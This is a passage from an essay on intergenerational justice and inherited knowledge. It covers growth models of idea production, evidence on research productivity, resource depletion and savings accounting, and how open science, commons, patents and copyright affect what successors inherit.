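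Baier, Meyer and Thompson's duty handles harmful knowledge better than indirect reciprocity does, because it protects only highly valuable goods. A method whose only use is mass murder would not qualify, so destroying the last copy would be permissible. Publishing the method could even violate the duty, if the publisher meant it to wreck the institutions that other people's projects depend on. Findings that are both valuable and dangerous are the difficult cases, because respect for a valuable finding might forbid destroying it without requiring anyone to publish it.

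### Who should profit from inherited knowledge

In *Unjust Deserts* (2008), Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly use inherited knowledge to argue about the distribution of wealth among people alive now. The publisher's summary gives the strongest version of their claim, that up to 90 percent of current economic output derives from society's collective inheritance, to which no one person has a special claim.

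The figure appears to go back to the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 estimated how much of the growth in American productivity between 1909 and 1949 came from additional capital, such as machines. Alperovitz and Daly explain in an interview with James Lardner that capital accounted for less than 13 percent of the growth. Solow attributed the remaining 88 percent or so to technical progress in a very broad sense, which Alperovitz and Daly interpret as society's accumulated knowledge.

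But Solow's figure is a share of growth, and the publisher's is a share of output. If output per hour has grown by a factor of $g$, and new knowledge accounts for a share $s$ of that growth, then the share of today's output that comes from the new knowledge is

$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

With $s = 0.88$ and output doubled, the result is 44 percent. *Spreading the Wealth*, a review in The Nation, reports that an hour of American work now produces about fifteen times as much as in 1870. If Solow's share held for that period, the result would be about 82 percent. The claim of up to 90 percent is therefore not absurd, but it requires extending his estimate well beyond the forty years he studied, or counting knowledge from before 1870. It also treats everything that capital and labour don't explain as knowledge, and some of that knowledge comes from people who are still alive.

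Alperovitz and Daly have a second argument that does not depend on the figure. Daly argues that if Bill Gates had had to work out for himself everything he learned from others, he would hardly have got further than a Stone Age ancestor. If Gates had never been born, a competitor would have written similar software. They also point to the telephone. Elisha Gray's claim reached the patent office on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell's, and Antonio Meucci had announced a similar device five years earlier but lacked the $10 he needed to register it.

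These examples show that society could have done without Gates or Bell, but not that it could have done without programmers and engineers. Software requires both arithmetic and people who can program. If we measure each one's contribution by what would be lost without it, we credit nearly all the output to both, so we cannot use this method to determine how much of Gates's fortune belongs to the past.

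Alperovitz and Daly conclude that the wealth knowledge produces should be shared much more equally. They suggest an annual tax of 2 percent on the wealth of the richest 5 percent of American households, which could pay for grants to replace student loans. They accept reasonable rewards for inventors, but doubt that Bill Gates would have stopped work if he had expected only half his fortune.

In *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice* (2010), Elaine Sternberg rejects the conclusion. She argues that Alperovitz and Daly greatly undervalue individual intellectual work and apply the idea of justice where it is at best a metaphor. She also says they are confused about society, rights, causality and gifts.

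Even if the 90 percent figure is right, Sternberg has good reason to say that redistribution does not follow from it. If one heir takes the family house, the others go without, so equal claims to the house mean dividing it or its price. But Gates's use of arithmetic left no less of it for anyone else. So people can have an equal claim to use inherited knowledge without having an equal claim to the money someone else makes from it.

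The best reply is that many people never really receive the inheritance. Someone who cannot afford university will understand much less of modern physics than someone who can, even if every textbook is in the public library. This supports the education grants more directly than it supports equal wealth. It also supports opening knowledge to people now, but Alperovitz and Daly say much less about what their own generation must add or preserve for the next.

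They measure the inheritance by what it contributes to output, so a profitable but dangerous technique would count in full. But a government could share the proceeds without sharing the technique. For example, it could tax a company that makes explosives and spend the money on schools without publishing the formula.

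## How a stock of knowledge grows and what it is worth to successors

Alperovitz and Daly ask how much of today's income comes from knowledge that others left behind. Economists who study long-run growth ask how much richer one more discovery today would make later generations. Their answer starts from the fact that knowledge is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others.

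### Two factories and one design

Romer imagines a company that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, which together hold 2 million megabytes. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, but he must mean bytes.) To double its output, the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design in both. If it had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it might have had a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would have produced 6 million megabytes a year. So doubling everything, including the design work, triples the output.

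Let $F(A, X)$ be the output that a company gets from knowledge $A$ and rival inputs $X$, such as workers and machines. Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles the output, so $F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)$. If extra knowledge is at all useful, doubling both more than doubles the output, so $F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)$. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the economist Charles Jones explains that a person's income therefore depends on the number of machines per person but on the total stock of ideas. If a generation leaves a thousand machines to a population that then doubles, each person has half as many to work with, but everyone can still use the whole of any theorem it leaves. The three-generation example of Rawls's schedule did not account for this difference, because it added up machines and knowledge in the same units.

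Increasing returns also make it hard to pay for discoveries. If a company in a competitive market pays its workers and the owners of its machines what they add to output, it has no revenue left for the designers. Romer concludes that either a government must pay for the design or the company must be able to charge more than the drives cost to make. In his model, patents allow the higher price but restrict only one use of a design. The owner of a patent on a widget can stop other people from selling widgets, but not from reading her patent application and using what they learn to invent something else.

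### The growth equation

Romer assumes that the number of new designs each year is proportional both to the amount of research and to the stock of designs that already exist. An engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer of a century ago, he argues, because she can use a hundred more years of solved problems. If he is right, doubling the number of researchers should double the rate of growth. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts predictions of this kind, and he modified the model. Economists often write the result as

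$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of knowledge, $t$ is time in years, and $dA/dt$ is the new knowledge that people produce per year. $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive they are in general. If the exponent $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much, but if it is lower, they find less than that because they partly repeat each other's work, as Cormack and the Kyiv group did.

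The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. Earlier findings can help researchers, but earlier researchers may also have made the easy discoveries. $\phi$ is positive if the help outweighs the shortage of easy discoveries, and negative if the reverse is true. In Romer's case, both $\lambda$ and $\phi$ equal 1.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of knowledge, $g$:

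$$g = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi - 1}$$

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate $n$. Then $L^{\lambda}$ grows at the rate $\lambda n$, which pushes $g$ up. When $\phi$ is below 1, $A^{\phi-1}$ shrinks at the rate $(1-\phi)g$, which pulls $g$ down. Growth is steady when the two rates are equal, so in the long run

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1 - \phi}$$

If $\lambda = 1$, $\phi = 0.5$ and the research workforce grows by 1% a year, knowledge grows by $1/0.5 = 2$% a year and doubles about every 35 years. If $\phi = -2$ instead, knowledge grows by $1/3 \approx 0.33$% a year and takes about 208 years to double.

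The constant $\delta$ does not appear in the long-run formula, so doubling every researcher's productivity, say with better laboratories, would raise the amount of knowledge at every later date but would not permanently raise its growth rate. Knowledge can keep growing at a steady rate only if the research workforce keeps growing, which eventually requires a growing population.

### What a single gift does

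Suppose one generation, through extra effort, leaves its successors 10% more knowledge than they would otherwise have had. The effect is easiest to see when $\phi = 0$, because then the amount that researchers discover each year doesn't depend on what people already know. An extra ten discoveries would leave successors ten discoveries ahead forever, but that lead would become a smaller and smaller fraction of the stock as it grows.

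The same thing happens for any $\phi$ below 1, except that the fixed lead is in $A^{1-\phi}$ instead of $A$. The growth equation implies that

$$\frac{d}{dt}A^{1-\phi} = (1-\phi)\,\delta L^{\lambda}$$

and the right-hand side does not contain $A$. A gift therefore adds a fixed amount to $A^{1-\phi}$, while $A^{1-\phi}$ itself grows at the rate $\lambda n$ in the long run. A small proportional lead $x_0$ shrinks at that rate:

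$$x(t) = x_0 e^{-\lambda n t}$$

The 10% lead has a half-life of $\ln 2/(\lambda n)$, which is about 69 years when $\lambda = 1$ and $n = 1$%, whether $\phi$ is 0.5 or −2. The lead falls to about 5% after 69 years and 2.5% after 139.

When $\phi = 0.5$ and knowledge grows by 2% a year, a 10% lead in knowledge puts successors about five years ahead. After 69 years, they are only about two and a half years ahead. Inheriting knowledge therefore mainly lets successors make discoveries sooner. For example, statisticians reached their own solution to the problem in Radon's theorem in 1936, so even if every scientist had read his paper in 1917, they would have had the result only 19 years earlier.

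A lead in knowledge can be worth a lot even if it fades. If income is proportional to knowledge, a 10% lead raises income by 10% at first and by less each year as the lead shrinks. If the lead shrinks by 1% a year, the yearly gains add up to $10\%/0.01 = 1{,}000\%$, or about ten full years of income spread over all later generations.

When $\phi$ equals 1 and the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate of knowledge doesn't depend on how much people already know, so the 10% lead lasts forever. Romer wrote in 1990 that he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out. But he also called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and a permanent lead depends on the same assumption.

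The half-life also depends on how fast successors expand their own research. If the research workforce grows by 3% a year instead of 1%, a lead halves in about 23 years, because successors would sooner have made the same discoveries themselves. If the number of researchers fell steadily forever, the equation implies that the lead would never disappear completely, because later people would make only a limited number of further discoveries. So a gift of knowledge may matter most to a society whose population is about to shrink.

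### What the equation leaves out

Measuring knowledge with a single number, $A$, does not separate discoveries that help people from those that hurt them. A cure and an easy way to open a common lock would both raise $A$. The stock also never shrinks, so the equation does not cover losses like the end of the Kyiv tomography project. Romer admits that his model has no obsolescence, because new designs never replace old ones.

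Romer also leaves out limits on access, assuming that every researcher can freely use everything anyone has discovered. In his version, a researcher's output is proportional to the part of the stock she can use, so if secrecy kept half of it from everybody, discovery would slow down by half. The same reasoning fails when $\phi$ is −2, because halving $A$ would then make each researcher four times as productive, which would mean that losing access to knowledge helps research.

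$\phi$ reflects more than the effect of what a researcher has read. It combines the help she gets from earlier findings with the shortage of easy discoveries, and secrecy removes only the help. If a company has secretly found an easy result, she may find it again, but that adds nothing new to the stock. Successors have fewer easy discoveries left to make because they already have those discoveries, so a negative $\phi$ does not justify secrecy or mean that leaving them knowledge harms them.

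The equation fits the world better than a single country. Charles Jones notes that nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only because of ideas from its own researchers. He also considers whether artificial intelligence might replace people in research. If it did, the number of effective researchers would no longer depend on population, and growth could speed up.

### Whether discoveries are getting harder to make

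Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence on the value of $\phi$ in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. In Romer's version, research productivity should stay constant, but they found it falling sharply almost everywhere they looked.

Their most famous case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is steady growth of about 35% a year, but keeping it up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers needed has therefore grown by nearly 6% a year over fifty years. With $\lambda = 1$, steady growth requires $1-\phi$ to equal the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of the technology. Here that is 6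 divided by 35, or a little under 0.2, so $\phi$ is about 0.8.

Charles Jones reports much lower values of $\phi$ elsewhere. For the American economy as a whole it is roughly −2, and for corn and soybean yields it is about −5 or −6. If −2 is right, the long-run growth rate in the worked example is only 0.33% a year, yet American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. He reconciles the two with a rough breakdown of where that growth came from:

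| Source of growth | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More years of education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Workers and capital in better-suited uses | 0.3 |
| A rising share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |

Only the last of these can continue forever, because people cannot spend their whole lives in school and the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. So Americans may have enjoyed several decades of unusually fast growth, and their successors may not do as well with the same effort.

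An analysis by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, attributes the dispute over this work to the choice of measure. Bloom and colleagues measure a discovery by the percentage it adds. Some critics would call research productivity constant if the same number of researchers kept adding the same absolute amount. For computer chips, this reverses the conclusion. Between 1971 and 2010, doubling every two years made chips about 740,000 times as dense, while research effort rose about 18-fold, so each researcher was adding tens of thousands of times as many transistors per year. The choice matters less for the economy as a whole, because when $\phi$ is −2, even the absolute gains are getting harder to achieve.

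A more serious challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They separate the step from research to ideas, which they measure with patents, from the step from ideas to growth. American companies now get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to, and companies still tend to have faster productivity growth when their patenting grows faster. But the average growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined. A 2025 version of the paper followed the patents of every American company over 46 years and found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting across companies. This partly answers the worry that companies are patenting more trivial things.

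If Fort and colleagues are right, researchers are still finding ideas and something else is holding growth back. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. In that case, a generation would help its successors more by removing whatever keeps people from using discoveries than by hiring more scientists.

But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. In one of the studies collected in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Funk and Owen-Smith examined 2.9 million American patents from 1977 to 2005 and found that newer ones did less to displace earlier technology. The number of patents can therefore rise while big changes become rarer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) adds that the alternatives to the Bloom explanation have also attracted criticism. Few people dispute that steady percentage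 growth has required more and more researchers, but the reason is still unsettled.

### The burden of learning

One possible reason is that researchers have more to learn before they can start. Benjamin Jones tested this idea in *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* (2009), using patent records and the ages of 55,000 inventors. Over time, inventors were older when they obtained their first patent, worked in narrower fields, and had larger teams, across a wide range of technologies. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the average age at which people produce notable inventions rose steadily over a century, and that the productive part of innovators' lives became shorter.

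A hypothetical researcher who starts work at 25 and stops at 60 has 35 productive years. If she has to study until she is 30, she has only 30, and society needs about 17% more researchers to get the same number of working years. Specialisation has another drawback that is harder to measure. Cormack's problem came from a hospital and its solution from pure mathematics, and the more narrowly people train, the less likely anyone is to know both fields.

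A generation can reduce the burden of knowledge on its successors by making what it knows easier to learn, but it cannot replace the easy discoveries it has already made. A good textbook might save every later student months of work, and a reliable program lets a radiologist use Radon's formula without following his proof. Bloom and colleagues would hardly count a textbook as an idea, though it may help later research more than a modest new result would.

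### Whether knowledge can replace used-up resources

The living also use things up, so what they leave depends partly on how far knowledge can replace what they used. According to the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, Jefferson and James Madison debated a version of this question in 1789 and 1790. Jefferson held that each generation has only the use of the earth and should not burden the next with its debts, and he proposed that laws expire every nineteen years. Madison replied that the next generation also inherits the improvements made by the last. He thought it was enough if the debts passed to the living were no larger than what the dead had advanced to them.

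Economists have tried to work out when improvements can balance losses. Suppose output is

$$Y = A K^{a} R^{b}$$

where $K$ is buildings and machines, $R$ is the amount of some exhaustible resource that people use each year, and $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly output responds to each. Suppose that $b$ is 0.05 and that fifty years' supply is left at the current rate of use. If people cut their use by 2% every year, the resource never quite runs out. Output then falls by $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$% a year unless something else makes up for it.

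Knowledge that grows by 0.1% a year would be enough, and even the pessimistic case with $\phi = -2$ gives 0.33%. That figure assumes a growing research workforce. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the growth equation implies that knowledge growth would fall below 0.1% a year after about 230 years. Machines might then make up for the slower growth of knowledge. Robert Solow showed that they can in principle keep consumption constant in an economy like this one, provided that $a$ is larger than $b$, the population is constant and machines never wear out.

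This optimism depends on the form of the equation. After 350 years people would produce as much as today with less than a thousandth of the resource. That is believable for oil, because people can get energy from the sun instead, but much harder to believe for phosphorus, because every crop needs some.

Under the Hartwick rule, named after the economist John Hartwick, a government should invest everything the country earns from depleting a resource, after extraction costs, in other capital. A country that makes $10 billion from its oil must add $10 billion to its machines, schools or research. For research, though, spending is a poor guide to value. A government could satisfy the rule by funding ten years of failed experiments, while Radon's theorem would barely appear in the accounts.

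Brian Barry, an early critic of Rawls, argued that justice requires people who use up a resource to compensate their successors, leaving them no worse off in productive opportunities than they would have been without the depletion. Compensating them with knowledge is a problem because its benefit fades. Suppose a generation's use of a resource lowers output by 1% in every later year, and it leaves 1% more knowledge as compensation. At first the two cancel out. After 69 years the extra knowledge makes up for only half of the loss, and after 139 years for a quarter, because successors would have made most of those discoveries anyway.

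Those successors may be much richer than the people who used the resource. So knowledge easily meets the standard of leaving later people no worse off than we are, but it may not meet Barry's. The best answer is to choose discoveries that make the loss matter less. If cheap solar panels arrive before the oil is gone, later people will hardly miss it, and both the 1% loss and the lead will shrink.

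Some losses have no such remedy. The Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights accepts that some scarce or irreplaceable resources add so much to wellbeing that nothing people build can make up for losing them. Knowledge can even lose its value along with the thing it describes. Papers on how to restore a coral reef are worth little to people who have no coral left. And a higher income does not give someone the living reef she wants to see.

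### Knowledge in savings accounts

Economists check whether a country is following something like the Hartwick rule by subtracting the wear on its machines and the value of the resources it has used up from its savings. Martin Weitzman (1997) and David Greasley and colleagues (2014) also added a value for technical progress.

The reasoning is that people who inherit the same machines a year later can produce more with them, because by then everyone knows more. Suppose they can produce 1% more in every later year. Let income $Y$ grow at a rate $G$, and let $r$ be the interest rate at which we discount future income. The present value of all those gains is then

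$$\frac{0.01\,Y}{r - G}$$

With an interest rate of 5% and income growth of 2%, this comes to 33% of a year's income. Very few countries save that much. The figure is also extremely sensitive to the assumptions:

| Interest rate | Progress continues for ever | Progress stops after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% of a year's income | 15% |
| 3% | 100% | 18% |

A country that uses up resources faster than it invests could therefore appear to be saving heavily or spending recklessly, depending on choices that nobody can check for decades.

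Technical progress is hard to measure. Economists usually start from total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain, but much of it may have nothing to do with knowledge. Charles Jones puts its growth in America at 1.3% a year but attributes 0.3 percentage points of that to better use of people and capital, citing research on the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans. In Italy and Spain, total factor productivity has fallen for two decades at a time. An account that treated it as knowledge would record a huge loss, even though Italians clearly still knew how to make things. It would also credit Luxembourg with knowledge that came mostly from other countries.

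Even a perfect measure would combine what people save with what they merely expect. The 33% figure depends on successors staying 1% ahead forever. If the living fund the extra 1% themselves, and the lead fades by 1% a year as in the growth equation, the present value falls to $0.01\,Y/(0.05 - 0.02 + 0.01)$, or 25% of a year's income. If the 1% would have arrived without their effort, they have saved nothing, although their successors are just as well off. A government that used the 33% figure to justify running down its forests would be counting its successors' own research as part of what it leaves them.

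## Rules that open knowledge or close it for a time

Romer's growth model leaves out limits on access to knowledge, which often come from rules. Universities reward scientists for publishing, while patent and copyright law let inventors and authors restrict how others use or copy their work for a limited time. Later generations can inherit knowledge under either system, but the two differ in how soon people receive it and who pays for it.

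### Why scientists publish

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that he thought scientists feel bound by. One was "communism", by which he meant common ownership of findings. Under this norm, a finding belongs to the community because it depends on the work of other people, living and dead, and the discoverer can claim only recognition. Boyle's law, for example, is named after Robert Boyle, but his heirs cannot charge anyone for using it.

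Merton thought scientists argue so much about who was first because discoveries are shared and credit is the only property a scientist has in them. He thought this shared ownership also explains why scientists disapprove of colleagues who keep results to themselves. The chemist Henry Cavendish left important discoveries unpublished, apparently out of modesty, and Merton quotes Aldous Huxley's view that such a man is "selfish and anti-social". Merton inferred the norms from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant, so his essay is better evidence of what they thought they should do than of what they did.

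In *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*, the economist Paul David (2001) explains why publishing can also be in a scientist's own interest. Scientists earn their reputations by being first, and nobody will credit a claim they cannot see. A scientist who wants credit therefore has to publish before her rivals, with enough detail for others to check the result. Other researchers can then stop working on the same problem, look for mistakes, and combine her finding with their own. A company that hopes to sell something based on the finding has reason to keep it secret, because its advantage lasts only until its rivals learn of it.

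Scientists are rewarded for being first, but they get much less credit for explaining a result well or looking after the data. Being first also doesn't ensure that a result reaches the people who could use it. Radon was the first to prove his theorem, but hospitals knew nothing about it for decades. The reward also discourages caution, since a scientist who holds back a dangerous result may lose the credit to the next person who finds it.

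David argues that this system is fairly recent. Medieval experimenters kept knowledge that gave power over nature secret because they thought ordinary people should not have it, and craftsmen guarded their techniques. Open science emerged in the late 16th and 17th centuries, and he traces it partly to the princes who supported scholars at their courts. As scholars came to use more advanced mathematics, princes found it harder to judge the quality of their work. If the scholars made their work public, other experts could judge it.

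University and corporate researchers now use much the same methods, so doing good science does not by itself lead people to share it. In *Understanding the emergence of 'open science' institutions*, David (2004) calls open science "a fragile cultural legacy" of western Europe, but he doesn't want it to replace commercial research. According to *The Republic of Open Science* (David, 2014), the two can make each other more productive if they stay in balance.

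### Knowledge as a commons

A commons is a resource that a group shares. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture. Each herder gains the full value of any cow he adds, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought only private ownership or government control could prevent this.

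Hess and Ostrom (2007) reply that Hardin was describing a pasture with no rules, whose users hardly talk to each other. Elinor Ostrom and other researchers found many communities that had managed forests, fisheries and irrigation systems well for a long time. Their rules varied widely, but most of these communities set clear boundaries, let the people affected by the rules help change them, watched for rule-breaking, and punished it in proportion. A commons in this sense differs from something that anyone may use however they like. *Open access versus the commons*, from Sustaining Knowledge Commons, also stresses this distinction.

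A knowledge commons is a body of knowledge that a community shares and maintains under its own rules. Comparing it to a shared pasture has limits, because knowledge is nonrival. Pollock accepts the comparison in *The Knowledge Commons is Different* but insists that the two are fundamentally different. Hess and Ostrom separate ideas from the artifacts that record them and the facilities that hold the artifacts, as does Levine, a contributor to their 2007 book. Artifacts and facilities are more like a pasture than ideas are, since a database can become corrupted and a library has a limited number of desks.

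As an invented example, suppose twenty hospitals share a register of patients with a rare disease. Any doctor may read it. Only the member hospitals may add cases, and an editor may correct them but must keep the old versions. A committee can exclude a hospital that leaks patients' names, and every member pays a yearly fee for the server and the editor's salary. The register could fail in several ways, but overuse is hardly one of them:

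| Problem | Shared pasture | Shared register |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Cows eat the grass faster than it grows | Mostly harmless, apart from a slow server |
| Free-riding | Nobody mends the fence | Hospitals read the register but don't report their own cases |
| Pollution | A sick cow infects the herd | Careless entries make doctors distrust the rest |
| Enclosure | A landowner fences off the pasture | A company buys the register and charges for access |
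| Lack of upkeep | Weeds take over | The server shuts down and the records disappear |

Writing rules takes effort. In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, Hess and Ostrom (2003) point out that everyone in a group benefits from good rules whether or not they helped write them, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The same is true of enforcing the rules. If twenty hospitals share a register, the one that spends months drafting its privacy policy benefits no more from the policy than the other nineteen.

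Hess and Ostrom leave open whether lessons from small, fairly uniform communities apply to something as large as scientific knowledge. One of those lessons clearly fails between generations, because patients in fifty years' time may depend on the register but can't sit on its committee or pay its fees. If the current members delete old cases to save money, nobody at the meeting will lose much. Hess and Ostrom call the discovery of future knowledge "a treasure we owe to future generations", but somebody alive now has to represent those generations when the committee sets its budget.

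### Patents and copyright as delayed gifts

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In return, the inventor must publish a description of it. Copyright covers an author's particular words, images or computer code but not the ideas in them, and in the United States and Europe it usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. When either right expires, the invention or work enters the public domain, where anyone, including later generations, may use it for free.

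Merton thought patents conflicted with the scientists' norm, although he noted that some scientists patented their work to make sure the public could use it. He quotes an American court ruling of 1897 that someone who makes an invention "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". If inventors are free to keep their secrets, a patent is best compared with secrecy. People can read a patent's description at once, while a secret process might die with the firm that uses it.

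A patent's description doesn't always tell readers enough. *Copyright and Distributive Justice* (Hughes and Merges, 2017) cites an American company that obtained the rights to 1,200 German patents on dyes and related chemicals after the First World War. In 1920 it was making just five of the intermediate chemicals needed to make dyes, because the patents left out details that German chemists knew from practice. Some early patents dealt with this problem more directly. David explains that from the 14th to the early 18th century, European rulers often granted monopolies to foreign craftsmen who brought in techniques already known elsewhere. The monopoly protected a craftsman from competition by the apprentices he was expected to train, so the town gained both a description of the technique and people who could use it.

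How much successors lose from the delay depends on how quickly they would have made the discovery themselves. If a patented invention gives them a lead in knowledge that fades by 1% a year, as in the earlier growth example, and every year's gain counts equally, about 82% of the total gain comes after a 20-year term ends. If the lead fades by 3% a year because research is expanding faster, only 55% comes afterwards. Copyright lasts much longer. If a 40-year-old writes a computer program for herself and lives to 80, it enters the public domain 110 years after she wrote it, when there may be no machine left that can run it. Other programmers can use its ideas immediately, however.

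### Who pays for a discovery

Suppose a new drug costs $1 billion to test and $10 per patient to make. Romer's argument implies that no company would pay for the tests if competitors could copy the drug and sell it for about $10. With a patent, the company can charge $110 and recover the $1 billion after selling to ten million patients.

Some patients who could have paid $50 cannot pay $110, so they go without the drug. Economists count this as a loss. As Hughes and Merges explain in the case of copyright, defenders of exclusive rights reply that counting it as a loss assumes the product already exists. By this reasoning, the drug would not have existed without the patent, so these patients are no worse off than before. Once the patent expires, patients and later generations can buy the drug for $10, little more than it costs to make.

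In Rawls's terms, a patent can therefore be a way to save. The people who buy the drug in its first years pay for the research, and later patients benefit. But the cost falls on people who happen to be ill, including poor people, while a tax could spread it across everyone according to income. A government could also pay for the tests and release the results at once. It would then have to choose which drugs to fund, and it would risk public money on those choices, whereas a company that chooses badly mostly loses its own money.

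The incentive argument is weakest for things that people would have made anyway. Hughes and Merges acknowledge the common objection that many works, maybe most, would be created without copyright, in which case the higher price shuts people out with no benefit in return. Radon proved his theorem without any prospect of selling it. Recognition was probably enough for him, but it won't pay for a clinical trial, so the rule that works best for theorems may work badly for drugs.

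### Too many owners

People may also use scientific resources too little because too many patents and other exclusive rights cover them, as Hess and Ostrom describe. The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg raised this worry about biomedical research in 1998, and the problem is now called the tragedy of the anticommons. Any of several owners can block everyone else, whereas Hardin's herders ruin the pasture because none of them can keep the others out.

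This could happen even if every owner is willing to sell. Suppose 100 laboratories could use a new medical test, and its value to them is spread evenly from $0 to $100. If one company owns all the patents on the test, it earns the most by charging $50 for a licence. Half the laboratories buy one, and the company makes $2,500.

Now suppose that four companies own one patent each, and a laboratory needs a licence from all four. If the other three charge a total of $S$, a company that charges $p$ earns

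$$p(100 - S - p)$$

This is largest when $p = (100 - S)/2$. If all four charge the same, then $S = 3p$, and each charges $20. The full set of licences costs $80, so only 20 laboratories buy it. The four owners together make $1,600, less than the single owner made. With $n$ owners, the share of laboratories that use the test is $1/(n+1)$.

Each company ignores that the other three lose some customers when it raises its price. They could do better by pooling their patents and selling one licence for $50, but they would have to agree on how to divide the money. The patents will eventually expire, but successors will still lack whatever the other laboratories would have discovered with the test before then.

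### Whether intellectual property can serve later generations

The American Constitution allows Congress to grant exclusive rights to authors and inventors to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". In *Intergenerational Progress*, Frischmann and McKenna (2011) argue that progress could include improving the lives of later generations. Courts and scholars have mostly taken progress to mean more and better inventions and creative works, and have left the market to decide which ones. The text doesn't require this reading, and some of the founders valued education for its own sake.

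Frischmann and McKenna think patents and copyright are well suited to helping later generations, because knowledge is nonrival and people can build on it. But these rights work through markets, which mostly respond to what people want now. Lawmakers can partly correct this by combining private rights with public commons, for instance through shorter terms or more freedom to reuse protected work. Where that is not enough, governments can fund basic research. Frischmann and McKenna compare the living to a dwarf on the shoulders of a giant, which is the past. The market makes the giant walk wherever the dwarf wants to go. The dwarf sees more than if the giant stood still, but another path might have been better for those who come next.

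They concentrate on showing that the Constitution permits this aim, and mostly assert, without arguing, that markets are short-sighted. Arithmetic supports that claim. Radon published his theorem in 1917, 54 years before the first CT scan of a patient. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar that arrives in 54 years is worth about 7 cents today. Even if Radon could have patented the theorem, a 20-year patent would have expired long before the scan. No company would have paid him to prove it for the sake of CT, so public funding seems a better way to support this kind of research than any change to the patent term.

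For copyright, a shorter term looks more promising. Suppose an author publishes a book at 40 and it earns the same royalty every year. If she lives to 80, copyright lasts 110 years. Cutting it to 50 years would lower the value of her royalties at publication by about 8% at the same interest rate, and readers would get the book for free sixty years sooner. Most books sell far fewer copies as they age, so the loss to most authors would probably be smaller.

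Hughes and Merges are more favourable to copyright as it stands, and they defend it with Rawls's just savings principle. They argue that copyright encourages people to produce more culture and information, which accumulates from one generation to the next if people preserve it. Because copyright is temporary, all of this eventually becomes free for everyone to use. That would never happen if lawmakers extended old copyrights whenever they were about to expire.

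Hughes and Merges's more original argument is that copyright helps preserve tacit knowledge. A feature film needs set dressers, sound technicians and many other specialists, who learn largely from each other. They argue that copyright helps these people earn a living, so they keep using their skills long enough to train successors. Hughes and Merges admit that there is no historical case in which a country suddenly abolished copyright and creative skills disappeared. They also mention that film-making continued in China under Mao. By their figures, musicians get on average only about 10% of their income from copyright and the rest from other sources, such as giving lessons. So teaching may do more than copyright to keep musical skills alive.

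It is also doubtful how much of this counts as just savings. Rawls was concerned with the knowledge and culture that just institutions depend on, and institutions such as fair courts do not depend on a film industry. Hughes and Merges show that temporary copyright is compatible with his principle, but a society that paid its artists from taxes and released their work immediately could satisfy the principle just as well.

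Digital technology allows owners to avoid the time limit on copyright. *Intergenerational Justice Between Authors in the Digital Age* uses Rawls to criticise authors who protect e-books and films with encryption, or with licences that readers must accept before opening them. These authors borrowed freely from earlier works because the law limited their predecessors' rights, and they now deny the same freedom to later authors. The objection is especially strong for encryption, which does not automatically end when the copyright does.

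### Who can use open knowledge

In 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on Open Science. *Open Science* (Dominik, Nzweundji and colleagues, 2022) quotes its definition, which includes free access and reuse, scientific knowledge in many languages, and research that is open to people outside the scientific community. Under the definition, knowledge should be open to "everyone", which could include later generations, but the definition does not mention them.

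*Reimagining Inclusive Open Science for Equity, Justice, and Sustainability* (Chan, 2025), a discussion paper for an association of research funders, divides the Recommendation into four parts: open knowledge, open infrastructure, public engagement, and dialogue with other knowledge systems, such as those of Indigenous peoples. Chan thinks funders in Europe and North America have concentrated on the first two. He cites an analysis that found that 52 policy documents from Europe and the Americas often mentioned equity but almost never explained how to achieve it.

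Fees are one reason equity is hard to achieve. Many journals are free to read but charge authors to publish, so a researcher at a poor university can read the literature but may not be able to afford to contribute to it. Dominik and colleagues add that two-thirds of the world's population does not understand English, and that slow internet connections make large datasets useless in many places. Translation and better connections would help these readers more than additional free articles would.

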